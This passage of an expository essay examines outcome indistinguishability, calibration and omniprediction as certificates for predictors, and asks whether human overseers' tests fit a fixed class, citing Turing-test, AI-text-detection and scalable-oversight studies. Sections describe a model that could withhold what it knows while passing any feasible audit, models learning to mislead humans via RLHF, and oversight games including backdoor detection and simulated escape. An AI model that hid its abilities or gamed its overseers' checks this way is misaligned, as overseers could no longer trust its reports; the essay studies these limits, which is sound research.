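The circuit certificate is by far the strongest of those based on the file. It implies the named-group certificate for every group that a small circuit can recognise, as long as the group is not too small for the tolerance. It is also the one that an audit cannot justify, because an efficient audit would pass the program in the secret-key world even though the circuit certificate would be false.

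The auditor's weaker certificate is good enough for many purposes. If nobody has the key and no checker can find the failing test, the program will not mislead any checker in a way she could have detected.

The doctor's certificate neither implies the others nor follows from them. It also depends the most on the individual, because a colleague may notice something different. If the hospital starts to record tremors, the circuits can use them too, and the program then needs a new audit.

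### Predictions that serve many purposes

Passing the right tests can make predictions useful for decisions that the developer never considered. A loss function assigns a penalty to each action under each outcome, and it differs between users. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the penalty is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one on a wet day. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry an umbrella whenever that probability was at least 0.1. If a forecast is calibrated, someone who has only the forecast does best by applying the same threshold to it.

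A user may also have other rules to choose from, such as "operate if the tumour has not spread". With an omnipredictor, for every loss function in some family and every such rule c in a class 𝒞, a user who acts on the predictions as if they were true has an average loss at most ε higher than by following c.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derive this property from a short argument. In the world of simulated outcomes the predictions are true, so no rule beats acting on them:

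simulated loss of acting on p ≤ simulated loss of c

If each side changes by at most ε when real outcomes replace the simulated ones, then

real loss of acting on p ≤ real loss of c + 2ε

Gopalan and colleagues define loss OI as the requirement that the difference between the loss of acting on p and the loss of c be nearly the same in both worlds. It holds if each loss stays nearly the same. Calibration is enough for the loss of acting on p. For the loss of c, the predictor has to be multiaccurate for the function ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)), which is how much the outcome changes the rule's loss. Calibration and multiaccuracy for 𝒞 are enough for every bounded loss if the rules in 𝒞 give yes-or-no answers, and for squared loss, cross-entropy and similar losses if the rules give numbers.

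In the one-attribute world, the rule "predict survival if the tumour has not spread" is never wrong on real outcomes but is wrong half the time on simulated ones. The program that outputs 0.5 therefore fails loss OI if 𝒞 contains this rule. In the parity world, every rule based on a single attribute is wrong half the time on both real and simulated outcomes. The program is then an omnipredictor for single-attribute rules, although it gives every patient the same prediction. An omnipredictor only has to match the rules in 𝒞, so the standard is easy to meet when those rules predict poorly.

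Omniprediction can require far fewer resources than multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues count their algorithm's calls to a weak agnostic learner that finds correlations of σ. The best bounds they know are about 1/σ² calls for multiaccuracy, with or without overall calibration, and 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration with error α. If σ and α are both 0.1, these come to about 100 calls and a million calls, ignoring constants. Noarov and Roth show that the data needed for omniprediction grows only as 1/ε² for a fixed class of rules, even for predictors that use no randomness. One earlier method for such predictors had a term that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion at ε = 0.1.

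### Why overall calibration strengthens multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy alone does not make predictions useful. Suppose 800 patients are either stable or unstable, and a program predicts certain survival or certain death for each of them:

| | Predicted to survive | Of those, survived | Predicted to die | Of those, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (400) | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Unstable (400) | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
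| Everyone (800) | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The average prediction matches the survival rate in both groups, which is 75% for stable patients and 25% for unstable patients. But among patients given any particular prediction, half survive, so the predictions alone don't help identify who will survive. The rule "stable patients survive" is right 75% of the time.

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that 75% is the threshold for this kind of failure. They measure a rule by its correlation with the outcome, which is 0 for guessing, 0.5 for a rule that is right 75% of the time and 1 for a perfect rule. If some rule in the class has correlation α, then predictions that are multiaccurate for the class have a correlation of at least 2α − 1. For a rule that is right 90% of the time, α is 0.8 and the bound is 0.6, so a doctor who guessed "survives" with the probability the program gives would be right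 at least 80% of the time. For a rule that is right 75% of the time, the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing better than guessing.

If pseudorandom functions exist, then for any reasonable class of tests, a predictor can be multiaccurate even though its predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues construct an example by adding a pseudorandom pattern to the truth and subtracting the same pattern from the prediction. The predictor is multiaccurate because the tests can't detect the pattern.

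Requiring calibration as well removes the problem. Let c be any rule in the class with values between −1 and 1, and let s(x) be 1 if the prediction is above one half and −1 otherwise. If the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate and calibrated, then

E[c(x)(2y − 1)] = E[c(x)(2p(x) − 1)] ≤ E|2p(x) − 1| = E[s(x)(2y − 1)]

The first equality follows from multiaccuracy, which lets p replace y in any average weighted by c. The inequality holds because c never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The last equality follows from calibration, which lets y replace p in any average whose weights depend only on the prediction. So guessing according to whether the prediction is above one half does at least as well as every rule in the class. In the example, calibrating the program without regard to the groups would make every prediction 0.5, which is wrong on average for both groups. Predicting 0.75 for stable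 patients and 0.25 for unstable ones satisfies both conditions and matches the simple rule.

The combination is still weaker than multicalibration, and the difference can affect treatment. The earlier program that met both conditions predicted 0.5 or 0.7 for patients who all had a true survival rate of 0.6. A doctor who sees only those patients and treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is at least 0.55 would mistakenly turn half of them away. Casacuberta and colleagues nevertheless recommend the combination in practice because standard regression and calibration software can produce it.

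### Tests made from decisions

If a checker uses predictions only to choose among a few actions, her choices can define the tests. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers predictors that give probabilities for several outcomes, such as seven kinds of skin lesion. A hospital uses these probabilities to choose one of K actions. Decision calibration requires the hospital's average loss to be the same on real and simulated outcomes, for every loss function with K actions and every decision rule that would be best under some such loss. The hospital is the distinguisher, and its loss replaces the test's output.

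By the same argument as for omniprediction, a hospital that acts on decision-calibrated predictions could not do better with a rule suited to a different loss function. It also knows its average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive years later or never.

Limiting the number of actions makes the tests feasible. If a predictor gives its seven probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible predictions, and full calibration requires the seven lesion types to occur at the predicted rates among the patients who receive each prediction. If a hospital only chooses whether to treat, its choice divides the predictions into two sets, and the test compares predicted with actual rates in each set. The auditor still has to consider every possible dividing line, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and lesion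 types. Searching through the dividing lines is harder. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

The recalibration method was tested on a network that classified photographs of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. With one plausible set of treatment costs, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied, but the two almost matched after recalibration. About five rounds of correction also narrowed the gap on 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, while accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On everyday images in 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the risk of overfitting was greater.

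The strength of decision calibration depends on which decisions it covers. Its decision rules use only the prediction, so the program that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly decision-calibrated in all four worlds. The hospital would know its losses exactly and could not reduce them using the predictions alone, but anyone who checked for spread in the one-attribute world would make no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the developer's guarantee to a hospital covers its patients on average, so the hospital can't offer the same guarantee to each patient.

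The benefits to decision makers also depend on what "approximately calibrated" means. Smooth calibration, a version that is easy to check, uses only tests that change gradually with the prediction. Suppose a program predicts each patient's chance of survival, and gives 0.499 to everyone who will survive and 0.501 to everyone who will die. A gradual test gives nearly the same value to both predictions, and the predictions are right on average, so the program passes with an error of about 0.0005. But a doctor who expects survival whenever the prediction is above 0.5 is wrong about every patient. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that adding random noise to such predictions restores some of the guarantee.

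### Passing the tests and being right

None of these certificates requires the predictions to be close to the true probabilities. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) recounts an even more discouraging result from older research on weather forecasting. Alvaro Sandroni showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the future can use randomisation to pass any test that an informed forecaster would pass. However, Fortnow and Vohra describe a fast test, and a process for generating the outcomes, for which an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving hard computational problems. A pass is therefore better evidence of knowledge when faking it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Another approach, in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), is to offer forecasters a contract whose payment depends on the outcome and see who accepts it.

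A second model can sometimes expose errors that the tests missed. Suppose it gives some set of patients a 0.9 chance of survival, while the first model gives them 0.5. Whatever their actual survival rate, at least one prediction is off by at least 0.2, so the disagreement identifies a group on which a model is wrong, even if nobody thought to test that group in advance. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that repeatedly finding such groups and correcting the models on them improves the models until they agree almost everywhere. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) explains that each update makes one of the models right on average for the group on which they disagreed.

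Two models can agree and both be wrong. In the secret-key world, efficient learners without the key can do no better than output 0.5, so they would agree with the program and with one another.

### New populations

Suppose a second hospital adopts the program in the one-attribute world, and 90% of its patients have tumours that have not spread, compared with 50% at the first. Then 90% of its patients survive, but the program still predicts 50%.

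Whether a certificate survives such a move depends on the class of tests. Let w(x) be how many times more common file x is at the new hospital than at the old one, which here is 1.8 for patients without spread and 0.2 for the others. The program's average error at the new hospital equals

E[w(x)(p(x) − y)]

averaged over patients at the old one. This is a multiaccuracy test with w as the test function. Here it gives 0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4, as it should. A predictor that has passed this test at the old hospital will be right on average at the new one, provided that patients with the same file have the same chance of survival at both. *HappyMap* (2023) describes this result and points out that the usual way to correct for a new population, reweighting the old cases, requires data from the new one. Multiaccuracy for a class that contains w requires none. According to Ye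 and Li, multicalibrated predictors often do as well as reweighting or better, and their own bound depends on how closely the class can approximate w.

The same move would do no harm in the parity world, where half of the second hospital's patients would still survive. The program would fail only at a hospital whose patients differed in parity, and no test of a single attribute would reveal that danger.

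The proviso about patients with the same file fails when the file omits something important, such as frailty in the earlier example. A hospital that admits no frail patients has a survival rate of 0.8, yet its files look the same as those of a hospital that admits everyone and has a rate of 0.6. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such changes, but the class must then contain functions of both the file and the outcome that describe how each new population differs. Someone would have to anticipate that frailty might change, even though no file mentions it.

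### Training a model to pass

Suppose a patient's true chance of survival is 0.5, plus or minus 0.2 depending on spread, and plus or minus another 0.2 depending on parity. A program that predicts 0.5 for every patient fails the test for spread with an advantage of 0.2. An overseer who saw this would reasonably suspect other faults. If the developer corrects the program for spread, it predicts 0.7 or 0.3 and passes every test on a single attribute, but its error from parity is as large as before.

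A pass is weaker evidence once a model has been corrected to pass the tests. If the model was never trained on the tests, an unknown error has some chance of showing up in them, so a pass is also modest evidence about tests outside the class. A model corrected until it passes would pass whether or not other errors remained. Each correction still brings the predictions closer to the truth on average.

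A developer who accepts any predictor that passes has no such protection. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each patient survives, and a program uses a secret key to predict certain survival for half of the patients and certain death for the rest. Its simulated outcomes look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so no efficient test that uses only files and outcomes can detect the problem. A board that saw the predictions would detect it immediately, because about half of the patients in each predicted group would survive.

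Seeing a model's predictions does not help an auditor detect that the model is withholding what it knows. In the secret-key world, a model with the key would know every patient's outcome but could still report 0.5 for everyone. An auditor without the key would find nothing wrong with the files, outcomes and predictions using any feasible computation. When a weaker checker oversees a stronger model, a pass can show that the model's answers are as good as the checker could have demanded, but the model may have been able to give much better ones.

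## Do human overseers fit a fixed class of tests?

Every certificate covers a specific class of tests, so it reassures an overseer only if her tests belong to that class. Someone has to fix the class before correcting the predictor against it, and the class has to contain every test the overseer may use later, even on a bad day or with better software. A regression meets these conditions easily because it runs the same test every time. A person's tests change as she learns, gets tired or answers carelessly, and her colleagues notice different things. She may also ask an AI assistant for help or discuss a case with the rest of the board.

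How much these changes matter is partly an empirical question. The closest evidence comes from experiments where people try to tell a machine's writing from a person's.

### Interrogators in Turing tests

In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and decides which one is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the recruitment site Prolific. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. They chose Llama-3.1-405B, with the same persona, in 56%. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from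 the 1960s, in 23% of its games.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of games, which easily passes Turing's test but fails outcome indistinguishability. Suppose a test outputs 1 when the interrogator picks the first witness. This happens 27% of the time when the first witness is the person and 73% of the time when it is GPT-4.5, an advantage of 0.46. An interrogator who knew this could reverse her verdicts and be right in 73% of games. For Llama, the advantage is only 0.12. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that being chosen more often than real people might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. But their interrogators received no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't discover that their verdicts were wrong more often than right.

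Results also differed between the two populations. Prolific workers chose Llama with the persona as the human in 65% of games and undergraduates did so in 45%, so the overall rate of 56% describes neither group well. The undergraduates could ask about campus life, but they did better with nearly every line of questioning. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy. Extra time didn't help either. In 15-minute games with a separate group of 205 people, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%.

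Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games. The most accurate interrogators used rarer tactics, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though they may just have been more skilful. A class of tests based on how most people question a witness today would leave these tactics out. Jones and Bergen expect the results to shift as people's expectations of machines change.

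### Readers of AI-written text

Most people do little better than chance at telling whether a machine wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Professional knowledge of the subject helps less than one might expect. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, an advantage of 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21.

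Some readers are far better than others at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to label 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones as AI-written, an advantage of 0.05. The five who often used such models for writing or editing flagged 92.7% and 4.0%, an advantage of 0.89, with no training or feedback. Russell and colleagues found the first of these five by chance and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who all did well, so the result isn't just due to selecting the best scorers afterwards. A developer who modelled "the human reader" on the four infrequent users would certify text that the other five could usually identify as AI-written.

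The five experts went on to read 240 more articles from several sources, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. The table gives the share of AI articles flagged minus the share of human articles flagged, for two of the experts and for the majority vote of all five:

| Source of the AI articles | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
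| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| o1-pro | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| o1-pro, humanised | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reader 3 treated informality as a sign of a human author, which worked until a model wrote informally. The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Skilled readers can still often recognize text from newer models. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a single informed reader correctly identified whether a person or Claude had written 108 of 120 introductions to research articles.

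These experiments show what people can detect, but not that a language model's probabilities are wrong. Russell and colleagues set GPT-4o and Claude to pick the most likely next token nearly every time. An indistinguishability guarantee concerns outcomes drawn at random from the model's probabilities, which would produce less predictable text. Some readers may have detected how the tokens were chosen rather than an error in the probabilities.

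### Practice and fatigue

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues came closer to comparing real and simulated outcomes for the same case. They gave the first 500 words of existing Czech texts to GPT-4o, which also picked the most likely tokens, and asked it to continue. Then 254 native speakers each saw 17 pairs of short passages, one from the original continuation and one from the model's, and chose the one they thought was human. Some of them, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they were right.

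People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who did not. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, but without it they did not rise. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. As in the Turing tests, reversing those answers would have made them more accurate, and feedback seems to have corrected this problem. An overseer's test can therefore change substantially within a single session.

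Fatigue may reverse the gains a person makes with practice. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 1,054 people to rate fragments of news. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake. The evidence is weak because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves very little human text for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people rating at least five fragments each would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the study counts 2,318. Still, fatigue among checkers is familiar enough that an audit plan should not assume people will keep performing as they did on their first 20 files.

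### The case for one large class

Defenders of a fixed class can accept all of this and reply that the class only has to be large enough. Noise is the easiest part. Suppose a doctor's test has an advantage of 0.2 when she applies it carefully, but she gives the opposite verdict by accident in 20% of cases. Her advantage falls to

0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.12

Random slips always shrink the advantage in this way, so a predictor that passes a careful reader's test still passes when that reader makes such slips. A reader so tired that she calls everything fake has an advantage of zero, because she gives real and simulated cases the same verdict. If a board assigns each case to a random member, its advantage can't exceed that of its best member.

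An overseer who learns can still fit a fixed class of tests. Circuits can have facts and rules built in, so a predictor that passes every circuit up to a given size already passes any test within that size that she might later learn to apply. If five readers each apply a test of s gates and take a majority vote, the combined test needs 5s gates plus a few more for counting. By Dwork and colleagues' bound, a predictor about five times as large can pass it.

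A short list of tests has no such reserve. In the sex-and-age example, a board member who checks only sex and another who checks only age would each find nothing wrong. Together they could find the error, but a list with one test per member would miss it.

The defence assumes that human judgement is a computation of limited size, and it doesn't cover a doctor who has seen the patient. Within those limits, it is right that a large enough class of circuits can allow for people changing how they judge. Such changes are still a serious problem for any class built from a sample of people's past behaviour.

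### Larger classes and better assistants

Nobody can search a class of that size, so a real certificate has to cover a smaller one, such as boosted trees on chosen features. An overseer can easily use a test outside that smaller class. Using human verdicts directly as the target doesn't solve this, because training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports.

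AI assistants add a second difficulty, because they raise the size limit that an overseer needs. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked other judges to pick the human:

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| The original human interrogators | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
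| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% |

The conversations stayed the same, so the differences come from the judges. A commercially available program easily distinguished text that people could hardly tell apart. Newer models did not always do better, and some may have seen the earlier chatbots' writing during training, which would help with these conversations more than with future ones. But *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compares 72 models released over two years and finds no sign of a plateau in their ability to detect AI authorship. On 36,427 documents, the best models rival specialised detectors. They can also quote the passages that revealed a text's AI authorship, which might teach the overseer to spot such passages herself.

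A class of tests large enough to cover an overseer working alone may be too small after a single software update. A developer could respond by choosing a larger s from the start. But the standard construction needs a predictor many times larger than the largest test, so it provides no guarantee if the overseer's assistant is as large as the model under inspection.

### Guarantees that keep up with the data

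A developer can also correct the predictor continuously instead of certifying it once. In each round of Farina and Perdomo's online setting, a case arrives, the predictor gives its probabilities, and the outcome follows before the next round. Over T rounds, the difference between a test's total output on real outcomes and its expected total on simulated ones grows no faster than √T, for every test in the class. This holds even if the population changes or an adversary picks the cases.

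The method, called defensive forecasting, is easiest to see with one test. Let h be the test's weight on a case, between −1 and 1, and let Z be the sum of h × (y − p) over all past rounds, where y is the outcome and p the prediction. After the next round,

new Z² = Z² + h²(y − p)² + 2Z × h × (y − p)

If Z × h is positive, the predictor outputs 1, which makes the last term zero or negative whatever the outcome. If Z × h is negative, it outputs 0. So Z² grows by at most 1 per round, and after T rounds Z is at most √T in size. In this simple case, the predictor passes by cancelling its past errors, without estimating the true probability. Tests that also take the prediction as input rule out this strategy. The predictor then has to choose at random among several forecasts so that the last term is not positive on average. Farina and Perdomo's contribution is an efficient way to do this for infinitely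 many tests and many kinds of outcome, without going through the tests one by one.

In their language example, the average gap after T tokens is at most 4/√T for a test whose weights and features both have size 1. This bound falls to 0.1 after 1,600 tokens and to 0.01 after 160,000. If the test's weights are ten times as large, reaching the same bound takes a hundred times as many tokens.

An overseer may change her test during the run. Because the bound holds at every point in the run, the gap a test accumulates between two points is at most the sum of the bounds at those points. If she switches once, halfway through, her total gap is at most about 2.4 times the bound for never switching. The guarantee therefore remains useful if she changes tests a few times, but not if she invents a new test for every file.

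All of the overseer's tests must still be functions of features that the developer chose at the start. Online correction therefore works well when the cases change and fairly well when the overseer switches to other tests in the class, but it doesn't help when a new assistant computes new features. It also needs outcomes to arrive quickly, and a hospital that forecasts five-year survival would wait five years for its first correction.

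### Overseer strength as a score

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, do without a class of tests. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo score, like a chess player's, and the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two scores. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of games.

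A player's score in a particular game stays flat until its general ability is high enough to manage the game at all, then rises in a straight line with ability, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues fitted curves of this shape to language models in four games. They then estimated the chance of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company.

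All the Guards were models, but people could be scored the same way. A hospital could measure its doctors again after training, at the end of a long shift or with a new assistant, without having to list the tests the doctors use. But it would have no guarantee about kinds of error that the measured games did not contain.

A single score is also adequate only if a better overseer is better against every opponent, and evidence from human and automatic judges contradicts this. Reader 3 did better than Reader 4 on Claude's articles but very poorly on o1-pro's. Among Hager and colleagues' judges, Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time, while GPTZero did so 59% of the time. Against chatbots with a persona, Opus fell to 59% and GPTZero stayed about the same. Neither judge's score would show how well someone using both could do.

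Elo scores also measure something different from distinguishing advantage. Interrogators who picked the person in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 would score about 170 points below it. Yet their verdicts carried more information than those of interrogators who were right half the time, because reversing them would give the right answer in 73% of games. The Elo score is more suitable for an overseer who must act on her own verdict today, while the advantage is more suitable for a developer who wants to know whether people's reactions contain evidence of an error.

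### An experiment with the same inputs

An experiment could settle whether a practical class of tests covers real people, at least for one task. The developer would correct a predictor until it passes a class that an auditor can search in practice, such as boosted trees on a fixed set of features, and confirm on fresh cases that no test the auditor finds has an advantage above 0.02. People would then see an outcome, along with exactly the inputs that the predictor and the tests had, and say whether the outcome is real or simulated. Because they would have no side information, a human advantage clearly above 0.02 would mean that they use a test the auditor did not find, either because it is outside the class or because the auditor's search missed it.

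The design needs two controls. The first is a predictor with a planted error, which would show whether participants are paying attention, as ELIZA did in the Turing tests. The second compares real outcomes with other real outcomes and should give an advantage of zero. Participants would work with or without feedback, with or without an assistant, and alone or in groups of five. Some should have long experience of the task. An advantage in either direction would count, because people who are reliably wrong are still detecting a difference.

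To show with 80% power that an advantage of 0.05 exceeds the tolerance of 0.02, such an experiment would need about 4,400 real and 4,400 simulated outcomes in each condition, or almost 300 sessions of 30 cases. It would need more if some cases or participants are unusual.

In Tabach's (2026) *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half first read a warning that a detector would scan the result. Tabach found no difference between the two groups' texts in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other measured feature. But when 251 people compared the pieces in 1,999 pairs, they picked the warned writer's as human 54.1% of the time. They may have noticed something that Tabach didn't measure. With only 41 documents, however, a few writers who happened to sound natural could produce the same result, and a real difference in the measured features could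 easily go undetected. Alur and colleagues' radiologists, who saw the same X-rays as the models, are better evidence, although the class of tests there contained only eight models' verdicts.

If people failed to catch the certified predictor, the result would hold only for those people with those tools, and the experimenters should repeat the experiment with each new generation of assistants. If people succeeded, the developer could train a model to imitate their verdicts and use it to correct the predictor. The usual limit on the number of corrections would then apply, and it doesn't require anyone to fix a class of tests in advance. If the imitation is faithful and the predictor started by predicting 0.5 for everyone, people could catch it with an advantage above 0.05 at most 100 times, however much they learned and whatever software they used, as long as Nature stayed the same.
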